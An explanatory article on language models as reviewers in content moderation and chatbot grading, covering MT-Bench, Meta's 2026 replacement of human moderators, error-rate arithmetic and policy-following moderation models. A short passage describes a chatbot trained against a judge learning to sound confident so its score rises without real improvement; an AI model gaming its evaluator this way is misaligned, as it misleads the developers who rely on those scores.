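# AI models as reviewers in content moderation and evaluation, and how they fail

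## What a reviewer does, and what changes when the reviewer is a model

A model reviewer is a language model that judges an item in place of a person or alongside one. The item may be a reported social media post, a chatbot's answer, or a text that a company has to check against a written policy. When the item is another model's output, researchers usually call the reviewer an LLM (large language model) judge. Platforms use model reviewers to help decide what stays online. AI developers use them to rank and, increasingly, train their systems. Content moderators and paid raters used to do this work, and in many places still do part of it.

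### The six parts of a review

Any review, by a person or a model, has six parts. The reviewer judges an item against criteria, which are the policy, rubric or instruction that defines a violation or a good answer. It has some evidence, meaning everything it can see or look up before deciding, and it returns a verdict. Checking whether the verdict was right requires a reference standard, a set of labels treated as correct. The person the verdict goes against may also have a route of appeal. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the machine version as a function that takes the item, the criteria, the type of evaluation and optional reference answers, and returns a result, an explanation and feedback, but does not include appeal.

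A post from Brazil illustrates the parts of a review. In October 2020 an Instagram user published a pink image for a breast cancer awareness campaign, with a title in Portuguese. *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes the case, which reached the Oversight Board, the body that hears users' complaints against the moderation decisions of Facebook (now Meta). The item contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with visible female nipples. The criteria were Facebook's nudity rules, which ban such images but exempt breast cancer awareness by name; Instagram's shorter guidelines left out the exemption. The reviewer was a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort items into categories, in this case to spot nudity in photos. The evidence was the image, but the software failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" printed in Portuguese at the top left. The verdict,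 reached without human involvement, was to remove the post.

The user appealed to Facebook, which had already said that not every appeal would get human review, and then to the Board. Facebook noticed its mistake and restored the post only after the Board took the case. That was in December, after the October campaign had ended. The reference standard here is the exemption as both the company and the Board came to read it, and under that reading the post had always been allowed.

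In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare two chatbot answers to a schoolbook question about how much Benjamin pays for five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The item under review was the pair of answers, $115 from the first assistant and $295 from the second. The prompt listed the criteria, which were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For evidence, GPT-4 had the question and the answers but no answer key. It worked out the subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 instead of $280 and judged the second assistant correct.

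The reference standard is arithmetic, which gives a total of $280. GPT-4 also answered $280 when the researchers asked it the question separately. The sum is easy for models in 2026, but GPT-4 could do it too, so lack of ability does not explain the error. There was also no appeal, because a chatbot cannot contest its grade. On a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models), verdicts are averaged, so a single wrong one is hard to notice.

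### From moderators and raters to models that read instructions

The first automatic moderation tools looked for exact matches. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, describes keyword filters and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. A user could evade either with a small alteration. As the volume of posts grew, platforms turned to trained classifiers. Policy staff wrote guidelines, annotators used them to label posts, and engineers trained a model on the labels. The classifier therefore learns the policy only as the annotators interpreted it, including their disagreements. When the policy changes, somebody has to relabel the old data, which is often impractical.

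York and McSherry (2026) trace the spread of these systems in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, published by the digital rights group EFF. In 2017 Facebook called its use of AI against extremist content "fairly recent". A year later Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaida material the company removed, AI flagged 99 percent before any human saw it. In 2020 the pandemic cut the human workforce just as social media use jumped, and platforms relied much more on automation. EFF argued at the time that the emergency arrangements should be temporary, but they remained in place.

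A language model doesn't need a labelled dataset. An engineer puts the policy and the post into the prompt and asks for a decision. To change the rule, the engineer edits the policy text. Meanwhile, the older classifiers are being retired. Google's Perspective API, long a standard classifier for scoring toxic comments, will shut down after December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* mentions evolving AI capabilities as background to the decision.

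*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces how grading went through similar stages. Human raters came first, followed by automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its overlap with a reference text. These metrics are cheap to run and reproducible, but of little use for open questions with many good answers. LLM judges replaced them for such questions because they can follow a written standard without a reference text. Developers now use LLM judges' verdicts to rank models, as rewards in reinforcement learning, and to filter machine-written training data, so a judge's mistakes can end up in the next model.

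### MT-Bench and the figure of 80 percent

The paper with the bookstore sum is also the first systematic study of model judging, and later work still uses its vocabulary. It introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes on those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They added votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply.

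"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tried three verdict formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a sample solution to the prompt and works with either format. Pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

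The sample solution helped a good deal in maths. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials under the ordinary prompt. That fell to 6 when the same prompt also told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately beforehand and was given its own solution as the reference. Twenty trials is a small sample, and a reference written by the judge does not help when the judge cannot solve the problem.

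The paper became famous for its result on agreement, which Zheng and colleagues define as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a random question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance. The paper reports the two turns of the conversations separately, and in one of them, with ties included, people agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%).

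So a strong model could stand in for one more human rater, at least on questions like these, though this finding is narrower than "over 80%" suggests. Leaving out ties cut one set of comparisons from 1,343 to 859, and the excluded ones included cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. A developer comparing this month's version of a model with last month's is comparing models of similar quality, where agreement is about 70%.

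While collecting the votes, the researchers showed people GPT-4's reasoning when they disagreed with it. People found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have spotted something they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation; the study's design makes it impossible to tell which. The explanation in the bookstore case was also fluent, and it was correct except for its last line.

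### Why platforms and developers use models

The obvious reasons to use a model as a reviewer are that human labelling is slow and expensive, and that it cannot keep up with a training run that needs verdicts around the clock. In moderation, a model can also make it faster to change the rules. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a primer for the civil society group ECNL, quotes OpenAI's claim that moderating with GPT-4 cuts the cycle of policy changes from months to hours.

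Consistency is another attraction. A platform can give the same model the same instructions for every post, whereas pairs of graduate students judging MT-Bench answers disagreed in about one in five cases where both had a clear preference. But a model that misreads a rule is likely to misread it in every similar case.

Meta (2026) says its newer AI moderation systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. That figure doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language. Wisniak warns that language models do poorly in languages with little training data, but moderation can also go badly wrong in a major language. The second part of EFF's series cites leaked documents from 2020, according to which Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. The documents concern older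 systems, so they aren't evidence about the current models, but they are a reason to ask for accuracy figures by language.

The strongest moral reason for using models to moderate content is that human moderators look at horrific material for low pay and often suffer for it. York and McSherry are critical of automated moderation in general, but they call relieving people of this work its primary benefit. They add that the people hired to train the models face similar problems.

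Outsiders have a harder time establishing how well the models do the job. Google researchers reported 90% accuracy, measured against human verdicts on 50,000 comments, but as of April 2025 Wisniak knew of no independent research confirming the companies' claims.

### Four ways to place a model in the process

The damage a mistaken verdict does depends on what happens next. In its most limited role, the model sorts the queue, deciding which posts human moderators see first, or see at all. Meta has said that it uses language models to take posts out of review queues when Meta is highly confident that they break no rule. Even in this role, the model in effect makes the final decision on every post it takes out of the queue.

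A model can also advise. It flags a post and explains why, and a person decides. The protection this gives depends on whether the person weighs the case or just accepts the suggestion.

In other systems the model decides and a person looks only if somebody appeals. Appeals can correct wrongful removals, because the user who lost a post has a reason to complain, but they do much less to catch harmful posts that the model let through. Lastly, the model may decide alone, as it does in most benchmark grading and whenever its scores are used directly in training. These last two arrangements can be nearly the same in practice. The Brazilian user formally had a right of appeal, but there was no promise that a person would read the appeal, so the classifier was close to deciding alone. The Oversight Board therefore recommended that users be able to appeal automated decisions to a person in certain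 cases.

### Two error rates, and a trap in the word "positive"

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what matters about a reviewer. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 posts for a platform, and 50 of them break the rules.

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model passes the post | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

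Sensitivity is the share of items with the target property that the reviewer marks as having it, which in the table is 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of items without the property that the reviewer marks as lacking it, which is 855 of 950, or 90%. The model is right about 895 of the 1,000 posts. A model that never flagged anything would be right about 950 but would catch no violations. Wrongful removals accumulate even with 90% specificity, since 95 of the 135 flagged posts, about 70%, broke no rules.

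The same problem arises in grading. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, and it gives every system a perfect score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes subtracting the share of wrong answers a judge accepts from the share of correct answers it accepts. A judge that accepts everything gets zero, however accurate it looks on a strong system's answers. The model in the table gets 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7. A statistician can also use the two rates to correct a judge's raw scores.

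Which case counts as positive can differ between moderation and grading. In moderation it is normally a violation, as in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), while Lee and colleagues, in their work on grading, use a correct answer. Leniency therefore lowers a moderator's sensitivity but a grader's specificity. Both running examples are false positives, although the classifier was too harsh on the Brazilian post and GPT-4 was too lenient on the $295 answer.

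Both rates also depend on the reference standard, which is usually human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, and they treat the outcome as the truth, but people can agree and be wrong. The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* concerns two videos in which women in India and Brazil filmed men harassing them on buses. Human reviewers judged that both videos broke Meta's rules, policy specialists agreed about the Indian one, and human reviewers rejected both appeals. After the Board selected the cases, Meta decided that it had been wrong both times. The error on the Brazilian video came partly from internal guidance that required reviewers to remove it. If those labels had gone into a test set, a model that left the videos up would have been marked wrong.

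### Independence from the thing under review

A reviewer is independent to the extent that its criteria, evidence and comparisons come from sources other than the item under review and the system that produced it. It can lose independence in any one of these respects and keep it in the others.

If a developer trains a chatbot to earn high scores from a particular judge, that judge's scores are poor proof that the chatbot has improved. If the judge overrates a confident tone, training will teach the chatbot to sound confident, and the published score will rise for that reason. The developer needs to test the chatbot against criteria that played no part in the training.

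The bookstore problem shows how a model reviewer can fail to provide independent evidence. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, but when it graded an answer that gave the wrong total, $295, it arrived at the same total. Zheng and colleagues attribute the error to the influence of the answers it was grading. GPT-4's working was therefore partly copied from the answer it appeared to check.

A reviewer may compare an item with something else, such as a rival answer, a sample solution, or a store of earlier decisions. Meta keeps banks of images it has judged to break its rules, and software removes new posts that match them. Popular Science's *Facebook's automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* reports on a political cartoon that entered such a bank by mistake. The software then removed each new copy of the cartoon because it matched the one in the bank. Users appealed and won,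 but Meta left the image in the bank until the case reached the Oversight Board.

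## How platforms hand moderation decisions to models

The image bank that kept removing the political cartoon was one stage of a longer process, and a platform can use a language model at almost any stage. Most public evidence about how this works concerns Meta, which in 2026 began giving language models a large share of the work its human reviewers used to do.

### The path of a post through review

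A post comes up for review when a user reports it or software flags it. Meta's software catches the vast majority of violating posts before any user reports them, according to the company's *Detecting violations*, which also puts the number of human reviewers at more than 15,000. The older detection tools are classifiers. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how AI teams build general models that can recognise what is in a photo or understand a text, and integrity teams build the enforcement tools on top of them.

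Next, software sends the post to reviewers who know the subject and the language, as Meta explained in *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). It also ranks the post against everything else in the queue. Meta bases this ranking on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, so a mild insult with a dozen readers may wait a long time.

Many posts never reach a human review queue. Under the system described in Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), software could remove a post by itself when a violation was "near-certain", and less certain cases went to people. How many posts people review therefore depends on the threshold Meta sets for near-certainty. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised its thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems and in some cases required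 several layers of review. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

Platforms adopted language models gradually. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would use them for a second opinion on some content (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*), and by May it was also using them to clear harmless posts from the review queues. Meta is now moving to an arrangement in which the model decides in place of a human reviewer, and the platform acts on that decision by removing the post, limiting its reach or disabling the account.

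Afterwards, people review a sample of the posts Meta acted on and label each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. The share of removals that turn out to be correct is called precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines in detail. The sample excludes harmful posts that the model let through, because Meta never acted on them. To account for those misses, Meta separately estimates prevalence, which measures how much violating content remains on the platform.

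### Meta's rollout in 2026

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published that December, reported that in one test the newest language models were better than both the company's automation and its human reviewers at spotting celebrity impersonation. Meta planned to move to such models "over the next few years". On March 19, 2026, it publicly announced that it would bring in the new systems wherever they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers.

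Under the announced plan, models would handle repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

In June the *Financial Times* reported that the change was much further along than this suggested. According to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, and AI was to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the motive and cited quality instead.

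Summaries of the article give different dates for when Meta's models began handling half of the requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, a Chinese summary published on June 25, 2026, cites people familiar with the matter as saying it happened "this year". The later date is almost certainly right, because Meta was still describing tests in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy the systems.

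The half also covers only requests that would have gone to a person, so it leaves out everything that older software was already removing or clearing by itself. The year-end target is less clear. In heise online's version, AI handles nine tasks in ten, while in the Chinese version, human review of some content types falls by more than 90%. If people had been handling 40% of the cases of some type, a 90% cut would leave them with 4%.

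At the same time, Meta told employees to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to Muse Spark, a model from its own Superintelligence Labs. The switch gives Meta more control over the reviewer, but test results for one model don't carry over to another, even if both receive the same written policy. The rollout has also reached advertising. MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026) reports that in October Meta was using a new language model to find ads that look harmless but are strongly suspected of steering people to illegal content.

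### What Meta's test results measure

In its March announcement, Meta reported that one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any existing review team had caught. That is a real gain if all 5,000 were scams. But Meta did not report how many attempts the system missed, which is needed to calculate its sensitivity, or how many legitimate messages it stopped.

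Another system cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. User reports at least come from outside the model, though they depend on people noticing a fake and reporting it. In a broader test, a system that had spotted a fake sporting goods shop reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. This figure is the least impressive of the set but probably the most informative, because it measures what users saw.

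In Meta's direct comparison with its human review teams on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as much violating content, and its error rate was more than 60% lower. By June the company was giving an average instead. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's November statement that the systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and also catch 10% more violations.

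If Meta counted mistakes the same way both times, the average improvement of 13% is far below the solicitation result. Solicitation must then have been one of the model's best subjects, and in others its advantage over people must be small. The model could even do worse than people in some areas, for example on hate speech in Amharic. Meta has not published a breakdown by policy area or language that would settle this.

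Meta also has not explained exactly who the "humans" are. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the model only when it consistently does better than current methods. The experienced reviewers' decisions are therefore the reference standard, and the people the model beat are presumably ordinary reviewers, many of whom work for contractors. It is useful for a model to predict experienced reviewers' decisions better than a hurried contractor can, but this does not show that those decisions are right, because a model can score well by repeating the experienced reviewers' misreadings of a rule.

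The public statements also don't say how many posts were in the tests, how Meta chose them, how often the human reviewers made errors, whether a missed violation counts as a mistake, or which model Meta tested. In November Meta attributed the 13% and 10% to its "latest tests", but it had already given the *Financial Times* the same two numbers in June, when employees had only recently been told to move to Muse Spark. The new model may have scored exactly the same, but more likely Meta had not published a new comparison.

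### What the models learn from past decisions

Meta trained the models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals, according to heise online's summary. These decisions are a sensible source of labels, since someone has examined each appealed post at least twice. But few appeals concern harmful posts that reviewers left up, so the sample is skewed.

The more serious problem is that the model learns the reviewers' habits along with the rules. In the Oversight Board's bus harassment cases, human reviewers removed both videos and rejected both appeals, and Meta later decided that all four decisions were wrong. A model trained on those decisions would learn to remove similar videos. If the experienced reviewers who label the test set had learned the same internal guidance, the test would count those removals as correct.

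Sony PlayStation had a version of this problem, which its engineer Ratnakar Pawar described at a 2025 conference that Bernard covers. Its classifiers had learned from posts that moderators had already judged, where protected groups were mentioned mostly in insults, so they marked friendly or celebratory mentions of the same groups as likely discriminatory. Sony used language models to write additional training examples with a better balance of benign and toxic mentions, which reduced the false positives without missing more real abuse. To do that, the company first had to notice the pattern and measure errors for each group separately, because a single average would have hidden it.

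As models take over more reviews, they will also have fewer new human decisions to learn from. Meta could train later models on the decisions of earlier ones, but the earlier models' errors would then become training labels for the later ones.

### Rare violations and misleading percentages

Because most posts break no rules, a reviewer with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 2.7% of posts violate a policy, the share in the benchmark ModerationBench, and that a model reviews 100,000 posts. Then 2,700 posts break the rules and 97,300 do not. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the model catches 2,430 violations and misses 270. With a specificity of 0.95, it wrongly flags 5% of the 97,300 permitted posts, or 4,865. It flags 7,295 posts in total, and about two in three of those flags are wrong.

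The same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, makes a much smaller share of wrong flags on a queue that has already been filtered. If half of 100,000 queued posts break the rules, it catches 45,000 violations and wrongly flags 2,500 other posts, so only about one flag in nineteen is wrong. A platform that tests a model on the human reviewers' queue and then runs it on everything users post should expect a much larger share of its removals to be wrong.

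Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, well above the one third in the first example. To reach 91% in that example while still catching 2,430 violations, the model could wrongly flag only about 240 posts, which would require a specificity of roughly 0.9975. Real systems reach this precision partly by acting only when a violation is nearly certain, which means they miss more violations, and partly by reviewing posts that earlier stages have already picked out as suspicious.

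Without such numbers, readers cannot convert "13% fewer mistakes" into a count of posts. The table applies the 13% reduction to the same 100,000 posts under different assumptions about the human reviewers. A mistake here means an innocent post that the reviewer flags.

| Assumed specificity of human reviewers | Innocent posts people flag | Innocent posts flagged after a 13% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,865 | 4,233 |
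| 0.99 | 973 | 847 |
| 0.999 | 97 | 85 |

The improvement spares more than 600 posts in the first row and about a dozen in the last. Meta may also be measuring mistakes differently, for example as the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and get 100 of them wrong. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 990 posts correctly instead of 900, and if its share of errors is 13% lower, at 8.7%, it removes about 94 wrongly. Under this reading, the 13% improvement reduces the number of wrongful removals by about 6%.

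Even those six can disappear if the platform reviews more posts. Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that when enforcement grows, wrongful removals rise even if precision stays the same. Growth is quite likely, since one attraction of Meta's new systems is that they can add capacity in any language on demand. The totals are already large. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted, which could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion items.

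### Whether the published figures have improved

In the third quarter of 2025, before the main rollout, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The later figures of 91% and 92% suggest that removals did not become less accurate overall when people were replaced, and they may have become more accurate on Instagram. This is the best public evidence in Meta's favour, and it counts against the idea that the whole system has collapsed.

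The combined precision figure is weak evidence about any particular group of users. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it acted on 200 million spam posts and 10 million violent ones, precision on the violent posts could drop from 90% to 50% and the combined figure would fall by only about two percentage points. Meta calculates precision separately for different harms to estimate how many removals are wrongful, so it could publish those figures too.

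Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But measured prevalence depends on how reviewers label the samples. On Instagram, it rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, apparently because Meta changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. That rise was about as large as the fall on Facebook that Meta attributes to language models.

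The labellers are now changing again. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity appeared in the next report. If the models that remove nudity and the models that measure what is left miss the same posts, those posts will count as clean, and measured prevalence will fall whether or not users see less nudity. Meta has not said how closely the two sets of models are related. People could check a sample of the same posts without seeing the models' labels, which would show how much of the fall is real.

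### What employees and campaigners report

Employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* in June thought Meta was moving too fast. One insider cited by The Decoder said the models still removed harmless posts or shadow-banned them (hid them without telling the user), and that there was too little oversight for such a quick rollout. Others complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, but Meta denied this.

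By November, Meta staff were telling the *Guardian* that the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and that "skeleton teams" were now trying to run moderation. Harrison Dupré reports that some teams had two-thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports deeper cuts, with some groups losing half or two-thirds of their people. One employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem before learning that Meta had disbanded them.

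These accounts come from people who may lose their jobs to the models and who see only the failures that reach their desks, so they cannot know the overall error rate. But they have seen the loss of experienced colleagues first-hand. That loss can make an error worse even if errors become rarer, because a wrong rule or a faulty model stays in place until someone with the authority to fix it hears about it. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period, and how long such a bug lasts depends on the people who notice it.

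Research outside Meta supports the complaint about nuance. Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and her collaborators tested whether language models can tell a hateful statement from a post that quotes it to object to it. Bernard reports that the models, including the newest commercial ones in 2025, failed in at least 15–20% of cases. Prompting them to reason step by step before answering reduced the errors substantially.

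Meta told the *Guardian* that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of political bias are baseless. It repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said that users can appeal. None of this contradicts what the employees said about languages other than English, since results can be worse in Turkish or Arabic even when the average is good. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that people who had wrongly lost an account often had to appeal to more AI.

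Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship of movements concerned with gender, health and justice, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts* reports that the 2025 count includes severe restrictions as well as removals, and that the 2024 count was 81.

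The numbers are collected case reports and cannot serve as an error rate, which would require the total number of such accounts and an independent judgement on whether each one had broken a rule. The count also rises when more groups learn that they can report to Repro Uncensored. The 2026 rollout cannot explain all of the increase, because a wave of takedowns and restrictions affecting more than 50 organisations began in October 2025. Meta denied at the time that censorship was increasing. Still, 657 cases are few enough for outside reviewers to examine individually, which would be a good test of whether the models misread posts about abortion or sexuality.

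### TikTok and Google

Other platforms have moved in the same direction, but there is much less evidence about them. In August 2025 TikTok announced that it would lay off moderators and use AI systems instead, as part of a reorganisation of its trust and safety work. Bernard, who cites the *Wall Street Journal* for this, gives no error rates from before or after the change.

Google uses a model for the narrower task of keeping posts that break its policies out of "Perspectives", a row of social media posts shown in some search results. The model retrieves relevant material before judging a post (retrieval-augmented generation), and its prompt includes clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts on the topic. People check its verdicts and feed corrections back into the system. When particular keywords tend to mislead the model, engineers add examples containing those words to the set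 of trusted labels.

A post that Google wrongly rejects is missing from one row of search results, but it stays online and its author keeps the account. Google can therefore use a strict rater that rejects many innocent posts. Meta would do far more harm if it used the same settings to delete posts or ban people.

### Automated risk reviews of Meta's own products

Meta has also begun to use AI to review changes to its own products. Before Meta launched a new feature or changed an algorithm, teams of people used to ask whether the change could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading and toxic content. In May 2025, NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that, according to internal documents, the company intended to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

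Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that identifies areas of risk and sets requirements. The team itself must verify that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

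Meta told NPR it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that human expertise would remain for novel and complex issues. According to the internal documents, it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could cut duplicated work and that a company could hardly be both fast and careful without it, but that people still needed to check the system. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, worried about the incentives, because most product managers are not privacy experts and the company judges them partly by how quickly they launch products. Krieger had seen earlier self-assessments turn into box-ticking that missed significant risks.

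The risk reviewer has less independent evidence than a model that moderates posts, because its information about a product comes from the people who want to launch it, while a moderation model is given the post itself. If a team hasn't thought of a way teenagers might misuse a feature, the questionnaire won't mention it, and nothing in the answers may prompt the model to raise it. The previous assessors could question the team and argue with it.

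For users in the European Union, decisions and oversight were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. Elsewhere, the main safeguard is Meta's audit of automated decisions on projects that no person assessed. An auditor who reads only the questionnaire and the verdict can catch a bad inference from the team's answers, but would have to examine the product to find a risk that the team left out.

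## How a model reads and applies written criteria

A reviewer that has all the facts may still apply the wrong criteria or apply the right ones badly. A model reviewer usually gets its criteria as text in a prompt, and several recent experiments measure how much that text determines the verdict.

### From policy to verdict

Meta's engineers describe the basic procedure in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Software joins an instruction, the policy and the content into one prompt, and the model gives a probability for each possible label. For a yes-or-no decision, the number that matters is

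P(violation | instruction, policy, content),

which is the probability of a violation given everything in the prompt. The platform flags the post if this number reaches a threshold, which engineers set using posts with known labels. In Meta's example, the prompt also includes the account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts. The model goes through the policy step by step, then fills in a short form with an answer for each rule and for the conclusion.

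The probability comes from the scores that a language model gives to each word it could write next. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a small moderation model from Mistral, uses only the scores for "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer is due. If those scores are z(yes) and z(no), the probability of a violation is

e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)).

With a score of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the result is about 0.88, and Shieldstral flags anything from 0.5 upwards.

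The threshold is less useful for models that reason before answering. Such a model has usually reached its conclusion by the end of its reasoning, so the probability it gives for "violation" is close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline post. Meta's engineers address this by sampling several lines of reasoning about the same post and averaging the results. If seven out of ten end in "violation", the post scores about 0.7, but this requires running the model ten times.

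### Criteria in the prompt or in the training data

A traditional classifier learns its rules from labelled examples, so it doesn't have to read a long policy for each post. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's and 26,298 in Meta's.

A classifier can still match a general-purpose model that has the policy in its prompt. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents Iris, a classifier from the company Reflection that learned its policy in training and returns a score for each of 14 kinds of harm. The paper compares Iris with models that had the same policy in their prompts. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision P and sensitivity R as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low. On users' requests to chatbots, Iris scored 88.8%, while the general-purpose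 model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 88.5% at about five times the computing cost.

The gap was much wider when each model could flag at most 5% of the safe requests. At that limit, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%, largely because a reasoning model's scores bunch near 0 and 1. The test was Reflection's own, but OpenAI also concedes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its policy-reading model.

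### Models trained to follow any policy

An ordinary language model may recognise what people usually call hate speech and pay little attention to how a particular policy defines it. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a training method meant to make this shortcut useless. For each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also changed the definitions slightly, for example by dropping one group from a list of protected groups. The same post could then violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so a model that ignored the policy would often be wrong.

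The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters, about 1% of the size of the largest models at the time. On the developers' hate speech test, it scored an F1 of 91%, against 87% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its score on harassment was lower, at 73%, but GPT-4o scored 30%. The two tied at 84% on Ethos, a hate speech dataset from outside the project. Two models with fixed categories, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, scored 83% and 82% on the same dataset. CoPE's advantage is therefore clearest on policies like the ones it trained on.

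The method also needs policies that different readers apply in the same way. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which excludes some of the hardest questions in moderation.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. It takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them and returns a verdict. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version was right on 46.3% of items in an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for the tool OpenAI uses itself. The model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right, so these figures understate its accuracy on any single policy. For example, a model that is right 86% of the time on each of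 five policies, with independent errors, gets all five right 47% of the time.

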